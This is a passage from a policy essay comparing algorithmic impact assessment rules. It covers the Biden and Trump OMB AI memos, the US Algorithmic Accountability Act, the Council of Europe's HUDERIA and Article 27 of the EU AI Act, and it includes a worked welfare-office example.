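Friedler and Selbst found more continuity between the two memos than they had expected. The Trump administration kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventory, the minimum practices and the duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply with them. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and removed election systems, adoption matching, child custody and most educational uses from the list.

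The cuts mainly affected individuals' rights and protections against discrimination. Agencies no longer have to notify people of adverse decisions or let them opt out, and the words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in the new memo. The Biden memo had required agencies to reduce disparities that led to harmful bias, even if they were legal, while the new one calls for agencies to look for effects that may break the law. President Trump has also ordered the government to stop recognizing disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because it hurts one group more, even if nobody intended it. If PATTERN overestimated the risk for one racial group, the Justice Department would have had to address the disparity under the Biden memo, but now it could argue that the disparity broke no law.

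M-25-21 weakened the requirement for public consultation, though Friedler and Selbst count it among the practices that survived. M-24-10 required agencies to consult "affected communities", while M-25-21 only requires them to give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. The end users of a tool like PATTERN are prison staff, not the prisoners it assesses. The exemption for pilots also conflicts with the institute's toolkit, which recommends consulting people while a project is still an idea. OMB does ask agencies to apply the practices to pilots "where practicable", and to let people opt in or out when possible.

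The 2025 memo strengthens the impact assessment in some respects. Agencies have to analyze costs, compare the AI with their existing process, include an independent reviewer's comments and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. The signature identifies who approved the system, which could matter if something goes wrong.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the practices for every high-impact use and to publish summaries of their waivers. The memo does not require them to publish the assessments themselves, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful assessment from an empty one. Friedler and Selbst expect compliance to depend on public pressure and on each administration's willingness to enforce its own rules. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can also struggle to work out when during a purchase the impact assessment should happen.

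### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The OMB memos do not bind private companies, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act would. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first version in April 2019. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules making large companies assess their high-risk automated systems. The bill covered data brokers and companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people. They would have had to study each system's effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and address the problems they found. They would have had to consult outside auditors and experts only where reasonably possible, and could have kept the assessments secret.

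Researchers at the institute welcomed the bill in *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019), but pointed out that regulators would have to define key terms such as fairness, bias and accuracy, which the bill did not define. They also warned that companies tend to turn flexible duties into checklists.

If the law tells a company to check its hiring software for fairness without defining fairness, the company's lawyers could choose a test that the software passes, put it on a form and file the completed copies. When a regulator asks for evidence, the company hands over the forms. After a few years, both sides may treat the form as the legal standard, even if nobody has lied. The Justice Department's column of "None" suggests that government agencies can do much the same.

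Tighter definitions would help, but they can write the wrong measure into law, as New York's hiring law did by leaving out age. The institute prefers broader assessments, which leave more to the regulator's judgment and so work only if the regulator has enough expert staff.

The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022, and the new version addressed some of these points. It defined the "critical decisions" it covered, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care, and set out in detail what an assessment should contain. Companies would send annual summary reports to the FTC, which would publish limited information from them and get a new technology bureau. But many of the duties applied only "to the extent possible", much like the phrase that the institute later asked OMB to delete. A company that found serious harm would have to try to reduce it, a weaker duty than OMB's requirement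 to stop using the system. The 2023 and 2025 versions kept most of this text.

The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, objected that the 2019 bill held automated decisions to a higher standard than human ones. The objection is reasonable, because a biased program may still be fairer than the manager it replaces. The 2022 version partly addressed it by requiring companies to evaluate the process that new software would replace.

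The institute gave the bill qualified support. Its researchers welcomed the first version, but two years later Moss and colleagues criticized the Act for letting companies attest to their own compliance. The first three versions died in committee. Wyden introduced the latest version in the Senate in June 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

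## Fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act

While the Algorithmic Accountability Act stalled in Congress, the EU passed a law that binds private companies as well as governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by risk and put most of the duties for high-risk systems on providers, the organizations that develop or market them. It required providers to check their products against technical requirements but did not require anyone to study how a system affected human rights.

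Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends the legal freedoms of civic groups, objected to this gap in two papers. They announced both on November 23, 2021, in ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*. A human rights impact assessment evaluates a project or system against international human rights standards. The practice grew out of nonbinding UN principles for business that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The two organizations wanted EU law to require these assessments.

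### What the institute and ECNL asked for

The shorter paper, Data & Society and ECNL's *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act*, makes seven requests. Developers and the organizations that use their systems should both carry out assessments, starting when a system is still an idea and continuing after launch. The law should state what triggers an assessment, and assessors should give priority to harm to marginalized groups. Results should go into public registers, with paper copies in libraries. A public authority should review companies' self-assessments. Affected people should help decide whether to use a system at all and have a way to appeal. The paper also asks for research on methods and for links to other safeguards, such as audits and data protection assessments.

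The paper is inconsistent about who would have the duty. In one part of its introduction, public-sector users would carry out a separate assessment. In another, all users would carry one out, with more responsibility for public ones. Under the first recommendation, the duty "should be generally applicable". The ambiguity matters because the duty in the final law does not apply to most private users.

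The two organizations argued that regulators cannot judge how risky a system is without knowing its impact on human rights. This is reasonable, but it becomes circular if only high-risk systems need an assessment, because somebody then has to know the risk beforehand. In their longer paper, they acknowledge this problem and suggest a preliminary screening and a list of high-risk uses that can be extended. The Act has such a list, and the Commission can add to it.

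They also cited a Council of Europe consultation in which 81 percent of respondents picked human rights impact assessments as an effective way to regulate AI. This is weak evidence of public support because civil society groups were the largest category of respondents, and ECNL had encouraged them to take part and published a guide to answering the questions.

### HUDERIA

The longer paper was for the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. One of its committees was preparing for an AI treaty and had proposed a Human Rights, Democracy, and Rule of Law Impact Assessment, or HUDERIA. Five people from Data & Society, including Metcalf, Moss and Oduro, and three from ECNL responded in *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*. They supported the idea but spent several pages on how it could go wrong.

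The paper points out that the document an assessment produces does not by itself commit anyone to change anything. Without an agreed method, companies can do assessments when it suits them rather than when it would help the people affected. They can also use an assessment to make a harmful system look respectable, which the paper calls "human rights washing". An assessment done for show can therefore do more harm than good, especially if the body that should judge it "plays only a cosmetic role".

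They judge an assessment process by the ten components from *Assembling Accountability* and attach specific demands to each. A public body should receive every assessment and be able to approve the product or ask for changes. Assessors should be independent and have access to the training data. Criminal justice, national security and border control should not be exempt from public scrutiny. Assessors should treat an impact as more severe if the evidence about it is uncertain.

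The paper also calls for vulnerable groups to have real decision-making power, such as a right of veto. This would be hard to put into practice. If a landlord wanted to install facial recognition at the front door, some tenants might fear surveillance while others, after a string of burglaries, might want the cameras. The paper does not explain who would hold the veto in such a case.

The Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and its AI committee adopted the HUDERIA methodology as voluntary guidance that November. The treaty obliges its parties to manage AI's risks to human rights, but they can use a different method. HUDERIA's users analyze an AI system's context, engage with stakeholders, assess risks and impacts, and plan how to reduce them. This process includes affected people but gives them no veto.

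### How Article 27 works

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, the Act's term for users of AI systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for high-risk systems. The European Parliament added a compulsory assessment to its version of the Act in June 2023. That version would have covered nearly all deployers of high-risk systems and given representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond. The compromise with national governments that December covered far fewer deployers and dropped the six-week response period.

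The European Commission's text of *Article 27* applies the duty to two groups. The first is public bodies and private companies that provide public services. They must assess the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as policing, asylum, education, hiring and welfare benefits. The Commission's text of *Recital 96*, which explains the article, mentions private providers of health care, housing and social services. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply. The second group is deployers, mostly banks and insurers, that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

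The assessment has six parts:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the people and groups that the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they risk, taking into account the provider's information
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

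The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system, and update it if any of these details change. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, on an official template.

Many deployers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires when using personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If that assessment already meets part of Article 27, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant passages, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

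### A welfare office's assessment

Suppose a city's welfare office wants software that scores housing benefit claims for signs of error. The office receives 10,000 claims a month, and the software flags 500 of them. A caseworker checks each flagged claim, which takes about six weeks, and the office pays nothing in the meantime. According to the provider's documentation, one in five flagged claims is valid.

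The office describes this process and states that the software will run every day. It lists the people affected, including claimants with irregular earnings, whom the software flags more often. To estimate the harm, it calculates that 100 people a month (one-fifth of 500) will wait six weeks for money they are owed, and some of them will fall behind on their rent. The office also explains whether caseworkers can overrule the score, and it might promise a provisional payment after two weeks and a phone line for complaints.

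The office already has a data protection assessment that explains what information the software uses, who can see it and how long the office keeps it. The office can refer to those pages. But the rent went unpaid because of the decision to withhold money during the check, and a document about personal data could easily leave that out.

The office then submits the template and can start using the software without waiting for approval. Article 27 doesn't set a limit on wrongly delayed payments at which the office would have to stop using the software. The office can also complete every step without talking to any claimants.

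### How the law compares with the requests

| Request in 2021 | Result in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developers and users both assess | Only some deployers do a FRIA; providers have separate risk management duties |
| Assess from the idea stage until after launch | Before first use, with updates if details change |
| Give priority to harm to marginalized groups | Deployers identify affected groups, with no order of priority |
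| Publish the results | Most public authorities publish a summary |
| External review of companies' own assessments | The regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them |
| Consultation and appeal | No duty to consult; deployers describe how they will handle complaints |
| Research on methods | Not part of Article 27 |
| Links to other assessments | Yes, for data protection |

Providers have to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights as part of their risk management. For most uses on the list, though, they check their own compliance, which Moss and colleagues had criticized in the draft. It makes sense for deployers to do some of the work, because the software company cannot know that the welfare office will withhold payments for six weeks. But only the provider can retrain the model, which would help every city that bought it. The institute and ECNL were right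 to want assessments from both providers and deployers.

Most private employers are exempt too. If the warehouse that scores job applicants were in the EU, its software would count as high-risk, but the company would not have to conduct a FRIA, although a public hospital using the same software would.

Providers can also declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, and its deployers then have no duty under Article 27. Providers must register these exemptions, but since the EU amended the Act in 2026, the public entry no longer has to give the reasons, as *The AI Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out. The criticism is fair, and New York's hiring law has the same weakness.

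The recital says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. The recital is weaker than the consultation duty in the Biden administration's memo.

The registration rules published by the European Commission require public authorities to submit a summary of the FRIA to an EU database. Private banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public section of the database and omit the summary. The Council of Europe paper had specifically argued against exemptions for criminal justice and border control.

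These partial matches do not show that the institute or ECNL brought about Article 27. Many other groups wanted a similar duty, and the Parliament did not adopt its version until 19 months after the papers came out. The lab did not exist in 2021 and had no part in the papers. ECNL remained active in the debate and was one of nine organizations behind EDRi's 2026 paper, along with Amnesty International and Access Now. Data & Society did not sign it.

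### Duplication, cost and box-ticking

Companies that already assess data protection risks can reasonably object to writing the same thing twice. The institute and ECNL had themselves asked for links between the two assessments, and the 2026 amendment provides them. EDRi accepts this where the documents overlap, but worries that deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the FRIA. The amended text does not allow that, since it permits cross-references only within a FRIA, but the regulator would still have to notice that the FRIA was missing. EDRi also says that most organizations focus their data protection assessments on data security. It gives no figures, but the welfare office example shows how an assessment with that focus could miss the main harm.

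The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance "heavier than expected". It does not estimate the cost of a FRIA, and neither did the institute and ECNL when they asked for "appropriate resources". The expense would burden a small city more than a bank, though the city could reuse an assessment from a similar case.

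Box-ticking is the more serious worry, and a standard template could encourage it. A European agency could answer "None" when asked about risks, as the US Justice Department did, although specific questions would make this harder. The assessments' effect depends largely on what regulators do with the answers. The Act's EU-wide fines do not cover breaches of Article 27, so each country decides how to punish a deployer that skips the assessment.

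Organizations may also do assessments badly because they don't know how. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI, as well as experts, in areas such as asylum, education and employment. It found that many of these organizations did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Interviews can't establish how common this problem is, but the finding fits Metcalf's warning when the lab was launched. FRA also warned that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes unless the EU gave clearer guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

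### When the duty begins

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to wait until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. The Parliament and national governments reached a deal on May 7, 2026, less than six months after the proposal, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They dropped the link to standards and set the date at December 2, 2027. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

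ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the delay, which ECNL had opposed from the start, the most consequential change. EDRi argues that the EU should have provided guidance and money for regulators instead of reopening the law. That would have been better for people already subject to these systems, but it would not have produced the missing standards by August. The FRA interviews support both sides, since organizations that don't know how to do an assessment need help as well as time.

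The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before December 2, 2027 only after a significant change in their design. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, so a bank could probably buy an unchanged credit-scoring program in 2029 without having to do an assessment. This gives providers a reason to sell early, as EDRi warns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. By then the welfare office might have used its software for three years, and it is unclear what an assessment "prior to deploying" would mean.

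The official template exists only as a draft. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from FRA and released it with a draft explanatory notice on November 16, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers had until December 4, 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems, and anyone can comment on it until January 15, 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. Until then, unofficial guidance includes Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which advises EU-funded researchers on method and has a section on participation.
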